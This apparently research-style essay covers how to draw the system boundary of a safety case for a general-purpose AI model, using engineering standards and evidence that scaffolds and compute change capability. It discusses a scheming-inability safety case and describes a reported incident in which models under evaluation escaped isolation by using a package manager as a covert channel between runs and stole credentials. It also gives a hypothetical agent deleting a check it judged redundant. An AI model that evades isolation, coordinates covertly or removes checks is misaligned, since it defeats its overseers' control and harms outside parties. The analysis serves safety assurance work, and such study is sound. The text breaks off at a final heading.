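# Defining the system boundary of a safety case for a general-purpose AI model

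## What a safety case is and why it needs a boundary

A safety case sets out, in an organised way, why people should believe that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, and gives the evidence for it. The system's developer usually writes it before a decision to build, license or deploy. A reviewer then checks it for flaws, and it goes to whoever makes the decision. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to car manufacturing, health care and high-rise building safety.

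Safety assurance traditionally meant showing that a design followed the rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because firms could follow the rules without assessing the safety of their own plant as a whole. With a safety case, the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for the method and that critics say it gives false assurance, though most practitioners think it is effective. AI developers adopted the method late. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them the subject of a research programme in 2024.

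### Claim, argument, evidence

The argument is structured as a tree, with one claim about the whole system at the top. The author divides this claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and divides those again where necessary, until the claim at the end of each branch is small enough for a test result, a measurement or an expert report to support it.

Buhl and colleagues sketch such a tree for an imaginary frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Their top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, which they define as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. They support this claim with an inability argument, which is that the model is not capable enough to do such damage even if it tried. The argument divides into separate claims about dangerous capabilities, each with a red line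 that the model must not cross. The branches end in evaluation reports, the findings of outside testers who attacked the model, and a record of how experts chose the red lines. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. A critic would look for defeaters, which are doubts or facts that undermine a step unless the author answers them. One possible defeater is that the model scored low because the testers did not draw out everything it can do.

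Buhl and colleagues list the scope as a fourth part, which states what the argument is about and the conditions under which it holds. In their example, the scope includes a network with a trillion parameters, its fine-tuning to be helpful and harmless, an interface open to anyone with a free account, and an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The evidence has to show quite different things depending on how much of this the top claim covers, from the model alone to the whole system, including the employee.

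### What the definition leaves open

Feakins and colleagues quote a British defence standard's definition of a safety case. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* glossary entry, the argument must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Someone buying a ship's pump can identify the system, application and environment from the order form, which might specify a particular pump for removing bilge water from a particular engine room. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires the contractor to record these details, including the system's boundaries and the other systems known to connect with it.

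A general-purpose model comes with no such specification. Its users decide what to apply it to. They can use it anywhere with a connection to the provider or, if the developer publishes the model, on any sufficiently large computer. Even the system is unsettled, because people use "the model" to mean a file of parameters, a chat service or an agent working on a company's servers. Buhl and colleagues accept much of this openness. By "operational context" they mean roughly the setting in which people use the model, above all who has access and how, and they expect that setting will often be open-ended use by very many people.

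Google DeepMind claimed in a published safety case that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. A six-person team led by Stephen Barrett reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the software, memory, tools and guardrails around it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to some teams at the laboratory or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Their contact with Google DeepMind was limited, so a fuller description may exist inside the company. Without one, an outsider cannot say what would count as evidence against the claim.

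The object of assurance is the thing whose safety the author claims. The system boundary is the line around that object. The author must give reasons for trusting what is inside the boundary and may only state assumptions about what is outside it.

### Five candidates for the object

For a general-purpose model the candidates form layers, each of which contains the one before.

| Object of assurance | What this layer adds | What an author can begin to make claims about |
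|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numerical parameters, without any software around them | What the model is able to do, and the tendencies that training left in it |
| Served model | The provider's system prompt (standing instructions), safeguards and access rules | What a user can get out of the service |
| Agent | A scaffold: software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of steps | What the model does over many steps, and with which tools |
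| Deployment | One particular use, with its users, permissions, connected systems and operating organisation | Which harms are within reach, and who would suffer them |
| Deployment with its organisations | The working practices of the operator and the developer, such as review, training and incident response | Whether somebody notices a failure and stops it in time |

Safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a model, belong to different layers of the system. Refusal training changes the weights, so it is copied along with them. An input or output classifier is a separate program that the provider runs alongside the model to catch dangerous requests and answers, so someone who copies only the weights does not get it. Monitoring also depends on people, because an alert has no effect until someone with the authority to act reads it. Writing "with safeguards" in the scope of a safety case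 therefore does not define its boundary.

"Deployment" also needs care because it has two senses here. Buhl and colleagues use it to mean the release of a system to certain users or its application to real tasks, which can cover millions of different uses at once. In the table, it means one particular use. A claim about a deployment in the first sense covers a whole class of deployments in the second, and is much harder to support.

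The evidence is also spread unevenly across the layers. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and responses, without the user interface, people or patterns of use around a real system. Developers therefore have the most data about the top rows of the table, although any harm would occur in a deployment.

Suppose one set of weights is deployed in three places. In a chat product, a user asks for a program that would encrypt a hospital's files for ransom. The model declines, or a classifier blocks the request before it reaches the model. Calling the model safe in this setting means claiming that users can never, or only very rarely, get such help from the service. The evidence would be refusal and blocking rates under determined attack.

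In a laboratory, a tester runs the same weights with the classifiers switched off and tries to get the model to write the same program. Here, "the model is safe" has to mean that the model is unable to write it. If the tester succeeds, that claim is false, but the claim about the chat product may still be true.

The third place is a company that has given an agent built on the same weights write access to its code. The agent deletes a check that it has classed as redundant, a tired reviewer approves the change, and the product ships. Refusal rates have no bearing on this because nobody asks for ransomware, and tests of hacking skill have little bearing. Barrett's reviewers cite a precedent from 2012, when a faulty release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. The damage required only access to a privileged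 path and a failure of the ordinary checks, without unusual skill or concealment. For the agent, the claim that "the model is safe" depends as much on permissions and reviewers as on weights.

One remedy is to include the missing details in the claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI systems that act through physical bodies, says a top claim should identify the system and model versions, the range of tasks, the tools, the operating domain, and who has authority over what. Such a claim is clear, but it applies to little beyond the configuration it names, and a developer with many thousands of customers would want one that covers more configurations.

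Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that much current practice, from testing models before release to setting thresholds on training computation, wrongly assumes that safety is a property of the model. They compare the search for a model that nobody can misuse to the search for a computer that nobody can use for bad things. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further. It adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without the context in which it operates, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, and suggests that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler, purpose-built systems.

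*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that a blanket rule either way does not help. The two positions are less opposed than their titles suggest, because the reply is about where to put a measure, and a measure in the weights can support a claim about a single deployment. For example, refusal training changes the weights but can support a claim about the chat product alone. The sceptics' argument is weakest against inability claims. If a model could not produce a working pathogen design under any prompting and with any tools, that one claim would not depend on context, though it would be hard to establish.

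*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream safety, the traditional kind, assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Upstream safety concerns what a model might do regardless of the application, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Most of the difficulty over boundaries arises when someone mistakes an upstream result for a downstream claim.

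### Too narrow and too wide

The boundary of a safety case can be too narrow or too wide. If it is too narrow, some hazard is left out of everyone's argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) show how easily this happens in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a firm, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write the software for its robots, which share a workspace with people. RobotCorp is an integrator, an organisation that builds another developer's model into its own product or process. It already had an adequate safety case for code written by humans, and the team tried to add Google DeepMind's scheming case for the model.

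The two arguments left a gap between them. Google DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google and relied on the oversight there, which a customer doesn't get with the AI. The arguments also addressed different harms. Google DeepMind had left "severe harm" undefined, and the reviewers had set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. RobotCorp wanted losses below $10 million and a very low risk of physical harm to anyone near its machines. If a robot crushed one worker's hand because of a line the agent wrote, neither argument would cover it, even if every step in both were sound.

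A narrow boundary can exclude controls as well as hazards. Barrett and colleagues found that they could not make a case for the coding agent as first framed. They got further by redefining the system to include the software development process, the way the company learns from mistakes, and the robots' wider environment, because the argument could then include controls in those places. They also reduced the decision the case had to support, from deploying the agent to funding more work on controls and evidence. The exercise was a role play by a small team over twelve weeks, with no real controls to measure, so it is better evidence of how a boundary affects an argument than of whether the wider case would hold.

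If the boundary is too wide, the safety case has to cover things its author cannot control. A developer who claims that its model is safe in every deployment is vouching for the permissions, reviewers and backups of companies it has never dealt with. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually when a model is released for open-ended use, and suggest that developers may have to write cases for specific applications. They add that a broad scope would benefit both developers and society if a developer could support it.

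Integrators face the same problem because they build on a model they do not control. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update, so the application's owner cannot count on freezing the configuration it assured. RobotCorp therefore left the base model, as supplied, outside the boundary and assured only its own configured instance. If the model changed from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, the agent would lose permission to merge code until RobotCorp had validated the new version. This is sensible, but it does not make the supplier's model any safer. The safety case now relies on assumptions about that model, which somebody has to keep checking.

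A boundary that is too narrow is harder to notice from inside the safety case than one that is too wide, because a hazard that falls between two documents appears in neither. A claim that extends too far usually shows up as a branch of the argument supported only by trust in unknown parties. Whether a boundary is too narrow or too wide depends on the claim. A boundary around the weights may be enough for the claim that a model cannot help design a pathogen, but it is far too narrow for the claim that an agent will not break a robot's emergency stop. A boundary around RobotCorp's whole development process suits the emergency stop claim, but a model developer that drew it would be answering for another firm's engineers. Choosing a boundary therefore requires asking which one suits the claim and who is in a position to defend it.

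## How engineers decide what belongs to a system

Engineers were choosing system boundaries long before language models existed, and standards bodies have turned several of their methods into rules. The most general is in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, an international standard on managing a system from first idea to disposal. Engineers who follow it first name a system of interest, the system whose life cycle they are considering. They separate this from its enabling systems, which support it at some stage of its life but don't perform its function. Examples are the factory that builds it and the rig that tests it. The operating environment is whatever surrounds the system in use.

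Under the standard, what counts as the system depends on the interests and responsibilities of the person looking at it, so two authors can correctly draw different boundaries around the same machinery. For example, the manufacturer of a ship's bilge pump treats the pump as the system of interest and the motor as one of its elements. The shipbuilder treats the ship as the system and the pump as an element. An engineer who looks after the ship's electrical supply may treat the pump as part of the environment, because it matters to them only as something that draws current.

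A developer might likewise name its served model as the system of interest, while a bank that builds a loan assistant on it would name the assistant and treat the served model as an element. The developer's training cluster and test environments would be enabling systems. Customers never touch them, but a safety case that leaves them out can miss harm that starts there before anyone uses a product. For example, according to The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI systems under evaluation for cybersecurity skills had evaded technical controls and compromised outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

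### The control rule

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding out how a system could cause harm, offers a more specific rule. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) tell the analyst to first identify the losses that stakeholders cannot accept, such as loss of human life or sensitive information, and then draw the system boundary. They agree that a system is an abstraction in the analyst's mind, but they think the most useful boundary for engineering includes the parts over which the designers have some control, because safety engineers can only eliminate hazards or reduce their effects by acting on things they can influence.

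A hazard, in their definition, is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. Bad weather is never a hazard, because it is not a state of the system. A leak from a chemical plant is a hazard even when the wind carries the gas out to sea. The state must also be one that the engineers never want. "Aircraft closer together than the minimum separation" is a hazard, but "aircraft in flight" is not, because aircraft are meant to fly, even though they could crash. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, which in this example is that aircraft must keep the minimum separation.

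Under the worst-case condition, an author can't treat a system as safer because of luck. For example, a plant doesn't count as safer in the analysis just because the town downwind happens to be empty this year.

### One hazard inside three boundaries

In Leveson and Thomas's example, a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material, which can kill people if the wind carries it to a nearby city. The engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the city is, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. The table adds a narrower and a wider boundary to their example.

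| Boundary | Hazard | What the author must argue for | What the author may only assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cooling pump and its controller | Coolant flow falls below what the reactor needs | The pump's reliability and its alarms | The power supply, and what operators do when the alarm sounds |
| The plant | Radioactive material escapes | Pumps, backup cooling, containment and operators | Where people live, and the wind |
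| The plant and the surrounding district | People remain where the dose is dangerous | The plant, and also warnings, roads and evacuation | The wind |

Loss of coolant flow is the hazard in a safety case for a pump, but in one for the whole plant it is only one possible cause of a release. If the boundary is widened to include the surrounding district, the release also becomes a cause. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping such causes off the list of hazards, since naming some early makes it easy to overlook others.

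The evacuation plan moves in the opposite direction. Whoever writes the plant's safety case has to assume that nobody gets away in time, because that is the worst case. Whoever writes the district's can count the plan as a control, but then has to show that it works, perhaps with drill records. Moving the boundary changes who has to provide evidence for what, but it doesn't change the reactor or anyone's chance of dying.

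An assumption about the environment can fail even when no component does. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars were taken on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices worked as designed, but the design relied on the assumption that a car moving with its engine off is being stolen, which is reasonable on land.

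### Items and components

Car manufacturers use a more prescriptive method. Under ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers begin work on a safety function with an item definition. An item is one or more systems that carry out a function of the whole vehicle. In the definition, engineers describe that function, the item's interfaces, its operating environment, and its dependencies on other items and the driver.

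The function of automatic emergency braking is to brake when a collision is imminent. The interfaces include the request that the item sends to the brakes. The environment covers speeds, roads and weather, and the dependencies include brakes that respond to the request. Engineers need all this for the next step, rating each hazardous event by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause harm, and how easily the driver or others could avoid that harm. Sudden full braking, for example, is a nuisance in an empty car park but can kill on a motorway. Two of the three ratings depend on facts outside the item.

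Where the boundary is drawn also affects the ratings, because safety measures inside and outside the item are treated differently. Engineers have to rate the item as if it had no safety mechanisms of its own, so that they cannot use a planned safeguard to dismiss the hazard it is meant to control. They may count a measure outside the item in the item's favour if it is sufficiently independent.

The first entry in an item definition, the item's function, is hard to write for a general-purpose model because its function is whatever users ask of it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say that whoever sets the scope for such a system must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. They consider the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, particularly where capabilities depend on prompting, tools and other connected systems.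 If engineers do not know how the model will be used, they also cannot say how often a dangerous situation will arise.

Researchers at the University of York designed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for machine-learning components. Engineers who use it must start with a defined system, a description of its operating environment and a set of safety requirements. In the first stage, they allocate some of those requirements to the component. In the later stages, they translate these into measurable requirements, assemble suitable data, train and test the model, and integrate it into the system.

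If a self-driving car must stop for anyone on a crossing, its engineers work out how much distance it needs to brake, and from that how early the detector must find a pedestrian and how accurately it must place them. The safety argument for the detector is that it meets those requirements in that car. A drone maker who wanted to use the same detector would have to start again from the drone's requirements, because AMLAS defines a detector's safety only in relation to the system that uses it.

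This fits Leveson and Thomas's warning that the results of studying parts separately can be combined to describe the whole only if, among other conditions, each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole and no feedback loops connect the parts. AMLAS does not remove this limitation, but it requires engineers to start from the whole system and test the component again once it is in place.

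AMLAS starts from a defined system, but the developer of a general-purpose model trains it before customers decide which systems to use it in. During training, the developer therefore has no defined system from which to derive the model's requirements. An integrator can still define its own product and test the model against that product's requirements, but it will struggle with the data and training stages because the evidence for them belongs to the developer.

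### Long's objection

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the engineers' methods carry over to highly capable AI at all. He works in the field himself, as a PhD student in York's safety assurance research community. He argues that anyone who tries to apply the methods to such a system immediately meets unsolved scientific problems already studied as agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and how it relates to the world around it. If he is right, decades of practice in aviation or nuclear power do not settle whether the same practice will work here.

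Long starts from an idea close to the control rule. He imagines drawing a border on a large causal diagram of the world, usually with the parts the designer controls inside it. He adds that engineers normally limit the safety claim to stated environmental conditions, called the operational design domain, and concentrate on harm from intended use, leaving adversarial use aside.

Neither qualification transfers easily to a general-purpose model. Its operating conditions are open-ended, and its safety case cannot exclude adversarial use, since much of the worry about these models is that somebody will use one to attack a hospital or make a weapon. An author who drops both qualifications needs to know how the model will behave in untested conditions, and no engineering standard provides that knowledge.

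The objection is weaker for modest uses of the same technology. If a firm uses a language model to sort invoices into folders, gives it no other tools, and has a clerk check the result, its engineers could write a decent item definition in an afternoon without a theory of agency. Long's argument is strongest when the system is so capable and so free to act that nobody can list in advance what it might do.

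### Control without sight

Even for today's systems, it is hard to say what a provider controls. Leveson and Thomas describe control as a loop in which a controller acts on a process and gets feedback about the effect. A provider can act by revoking a customer's access, but it may see only the text that passes through its service. If it can't see the machine where an agent runs commands, or whether the files the agent deletes are backed up, it may not know when to switch the agent off. Anyone who relies on revocation in a safety case therefore also has to explain who will notice the problem and tell the provider.

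The customer cannot change the model's weights, but it sets the agent's permissions and can monitor its own machines. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, the security executive Evgeny Zaretskov argues that an organisation remains accountable for its agent because it chose the system, connected it and decided what authority it has. The control rule leads to the same conclusion, so it puts permissions inside the customer's boundary. But ITPro also reports that many firms lack visibility into their own AI deployments. Such firms can change an agent's permissions but aren't monitoring what it does, although they could.

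Hazards are also awkward to define here. Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer records. If the provider lists "the model issues a deletion command" as a hazard, it repeats the mistake of listing "aircraft in flight", because deleting things is part of an agent's ordinary work. "The model issues a deletion command that nobody authorised" is better, but the provider often cannot see what the company authorised.

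The provider must also assume the worst about the environment, as engineers did for the nuclear plant when they assumed that the wind was blowing towards the city. A general-purpose model might be connected to any software, with full permissions and no backups. The company's own engineers have an easier task because they can define the hazard as "the agent can destroy records that we cannot restore" and prevent it by giving the agent read-only access.

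The phrase "some control" is also vague. Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly, to include design and maintenance but also regulation, insurance, culture and the law. On that reading, a provider has some control over every customer, if only through its terms of service, and its system boundary could expand to include millions of strangers. If control instead meant being able to determine behaviour, a developer could hardly include its own model's weights, since it chooses the training data and method but cannot specify each answer. The rule is usable only if the safety case's author also asks which loss the case is about, and which things within their influence make a real difference to that loss. The boundary then depends on the observer's purpose, as it does in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288.

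### When the system changes its surroundings

The Hugging Face incident raises a further difficulty. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, a post on Petri Autio's blog (Autio, 2026), gives a fuller account of how OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models used a package manager, a service for distributing software, as a message board to pool discoveries across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep independent. Eventually they recovered Hugging Face credentials and compromised parts of both companies' infrastructure.

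Autio asks whether the agent was the weights, one running instance, the instance with its memory and tools, or the whole cluster that communicated through the package manager. He points out that each answer gives the engineers something different to fix. They might retrain the model if the agent was the weights, but closing the message board matters more if it was the cluster.

The control rule resolves some of this. OpenAI hosted the package manager, so it belonged inside the boundary, and the independence of the runs needed evidence like any other safeguard. Hugging Face's servers belonged outside, even after the agents had acquired some control over them, because the rule includes only what the designers control. The hazard was a state inside the boundary, in which a model under test could reach outside networks.

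Assumptions about a system's environment are harder to rely on when the system itself can make them fail. All machines alter their surroundings to some extent, but usually as a side effect, as when a power station warms the river beside it. An agent that is trying hard to finish a task may search for a gap that was assumed to be closed. Unlike the wind, which the system does not control, the worst-case environment is then something the system can help to bring about.

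### Assumptions in place of control

One reply to these difficulties is that engineers never had full control. Leveson and Thomas ask only for some control, and they want analysts to document their assumptions, including any losses they decided to exclude. The plant's engineers do not control the wind, so they design for a wind that blows towards the city. Car engineers record in the item definition what the brakes must do for the emergency braking to work. On this view, whoever writes an AI safety case may leave a great deal outside the boundary, provided that they state their assumptions about it and somebody keeps checking them.

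This is a good answer when the assumptions are specific. "Customers will use the agent responsibly" is useless because no observation would clearly show it to be false. A more useful assumption is "The agent's credentials allow it to read this database and do nothing else", which a short program could check every hour. The author also has to say what happens when the check fails. For example, RobotCorp's rule assumes that the base model of its coding agent stays the same, and the agent loses permission to merge code if the model changes.

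If the system could make an assumption false, checking that assumption periodically is not enough. For example, when a safety case depends on test runs being unable to communicate, its author should treat their isolation as a safeguard inside the boundary, have people try to break it, and monitor it during the tests. Recording isolation as a fact about the environment would leave the most important step of the argument unsupported.

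Under this reply, a provider that cannot see how customers use its model must get evidence from them or make a smaller claim. Ziosi and colleagues find limited guidance on drawing boundaries for composite or vendor-integrated systems, and no standard way to list a system's dependencies or to say who is responsible at each interface. Some people have proposed bills of materials for AI, which would list a system's parts. Under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, organisations determine their role, for example as a producer, provider or customer, but a firm that fine-tunes another company's model and sells the result has more than one role. Ziosi and colleagues say this leaves blind spots where one party's system joins another's.

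Even with better paperwork, people can check only the assumptions that somebody has thought of. The designers of the anti-theft device could have discovered their mistake by asking someone who had taken a car on a ferry. Nobody may yet have the relevant experience with a highly capable agent, and in that case Long's objection still stands.

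## How scaffolds, tools and computing budget change what a model can do

A model's test result carries over to deployment less well than a pump's flow rate measured on a test rig, because it depends on the scaffold, the available tools and the computation used at run time, as well as on the weights. Measured capability is therefore a function, *s*(weights, scaffold, tools, computation). A published score is one value of that function, though people often quote it as a fact about the weights alone. Customers can often change the scaffold, tools and computation after the developer has finished testing.

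### What search, code and memory add

Google's AI co-mathematician is a system of agents, many of them built on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, that can work on a mathematical problem for hours. Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, compared it with single calls to the base model on 100 research-level problems. One problem in representation theory, a branch of algebra, depended on the exact conditions of published theorems. The system searched the literature, found the theorems and applied them correctly. The base model could not search and could not reliably recall the theorems, so it tried more general ones and failed to match their conditions to the problem.

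The system rewrote the core of another problem, about geometric tilings, as a long list of true-or-false conditions and used a standard program to search for a solution that met them all. The base model tried to reason its way to the answer, which was much harder. It could also run code, but its test software made it difficult to develop and debug anything complex. Describing a configuration as "with code execution" is therefore too vague, because the phrase covers both a place to run a few lines and a file system in which an agent can build a program over several hours.

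Memory affects how long a task a model can sustain. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness (scaffold). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score for its own product, but the mechanism is plausible, because a person who forgot every plan as soon as they had acted on it would also play badly.

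### Twenty tries at a 5% chance

A model that rarely succeeds can still be useful to someone who lets it try many times. If it solves a task on 5% of independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 64% in 20 tries (1 − 0.95²⁰), 90% in 45 and 99% in 90. Evaluators often report this kind of result as Pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* separate runs.

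The calculation assumes that the user or a checker can recognise the successful try. Someone breaking into a server finds out at once whether they are in, but someone with twenty laboratory protocols may have no quick way to tell which one works. If they choose at random, their chance of success is 5%, the same as with a single try. An imperfect checker gives a result in between. If it accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in twenty, and the user takes the first answer it accepts, the user gets a right answer about 45% of the time.

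The tries must also be independent. Suppose the 5% is an average over many tasks because the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. Twenty tries per task would still solve only 5% of them. Repeated tries help most when failures come from chance, such as an early mistake, and least when the model lacks something the task requires.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system built for an earlier benchmark in the same series. The benchmark's puzzles ask for a visual rule that fits a few examples, and many wrong rules fit them too. The system collects up to 29 candidate answers from three companies' models, which work in text, images and code. Choosing among the candidates was the main difficulty. On the hardest puzzles most candidates share the same mistake, so a majority vote picks a wrong answer. Land had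 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read all the candidates' reasoning side by side and choose an answer. This solved seven more test cases than voting did, for 13% of the system's total cost. On one puzzle every candidate was wrong, so the system failed.

Land's system scored 72.9% on puzzles it had not seen during development, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2, which supplied 21 of the 29 candidates, scored 52.9% by itself at $1.90 per puzzle. The system mixes several models, so this is not a test of one fixed set of weights. But one independent researcher got this result using models that anyone could already use through their providers.

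### The size of the budget

A user can also let a single attempt run for longer instead of starting again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of this in *More compute, more capability*, using tasks in which the model must break into a small, deliberately vulnerable system. AISI estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) increased the estimated horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14.

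AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time the task would take a person. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the results don't show whether the agent ran out of tokens or the task was beyond the model's ability. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack one of its simulated networks, and no model it tested completed that attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

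Large token budgets are affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security firm Irregular, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Testing is expensive because evaluators run many tasks several times each, but an attacker who wants one success against one target doesn't have to pay for that.

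More computation does not help on every task. AISI saw every model level off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a set of health-care questions, and thinks that computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. More computation also adds little on some software tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quadrupled the budget of Claude Opus 4.5 to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed in a preliminary measurement (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). In a separate note on metrics (2026), METR concludes that a raw score is fine if it hardly varies with spending, but that a score which climbs steeply needs a metric that takes spending into account.

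### One set of weights, several scaffolds

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

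Those two scores came from different reasoning settings. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to none, it scored 35.2% and 96.7% respectively. The runs at maximum cost about $26,000 with the Standard harness and $17,000 with the Provider Adapter, so testers may not save money by using a simpler scaffold.

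ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well Astra plays with the features that OpenAI designed for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison, which the outlet had itself published, that mixed the two. It set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol, but someone who relied on the published comparison would have attributed the gain from the harness to the new weights.

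Google's system offers a similar but less controlled comparison. The research organisation Epoch AI tested it blind on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and it solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 19%. Epoch AI's usual harness limits the number of tokens, but Google's system had no such limit, and one of its agents could call Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system. The 29-point difference therefore combines the effects of the scaffold, the budget and the second system, which Zheng and colleagues do not separate.

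*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison of five models in three scaffolds, using the same tasks, which required browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model had to write a complete plan before it could use any tools. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, excluding runs affected by a software defect, or by 14 points if those runs count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points.

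The study has weaknesses that probably affect the size of these differences. ReAct had a web browser while the other scaffolds had a search tool, so the scaffold wasn't the only thing that varied. Starace also turned off every model's reasoning mode to save money, and a separate planning step may have made up for reasoning that the model would normally do by itself. Still, the result is in line with a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues, which Starace cites, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software repair tasks with little effort to bring out its abilities and 62.2% with a lot.

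### Gains measured in training computation

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because ten more points on a mathematics test may take more or less ability than ten more on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. For an addition such as a scaffold or tool, the gain is *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the computation used to train the model and *C′* is the estimated training computation that a model without the addition would need to match that model's performance with it.

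One of their cases was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests of facts and arithmetic it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so its gain on those tests was more than 20. Fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Another case was a verifier that rated 100 candidate answers to a mathematics problem and submitted the one it rated highest. Its gain was more than 26, though producing each answer took about 200 times as much computation.

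Davidson and colleagues sorted ways of improving a trained model into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing between solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of those they surveyed improved performance more than training with 5 times the computation would, and some more than training with 20 times would. They worked from other researchers' published results, often could give only lower bounds, and had little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 also doesn't mean that the model became as good all round as one trained with 20 times the computation, because the improvement may be limited to certain tasks, as a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic.

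The figures describe models from before 2024. Few organisations could afford to train a leading model, but many could afford a change that cost less than 1% as much. This still matters for safety cases because the developer may not know the people who extend its model's capabilities after release.

### The elicitation gap

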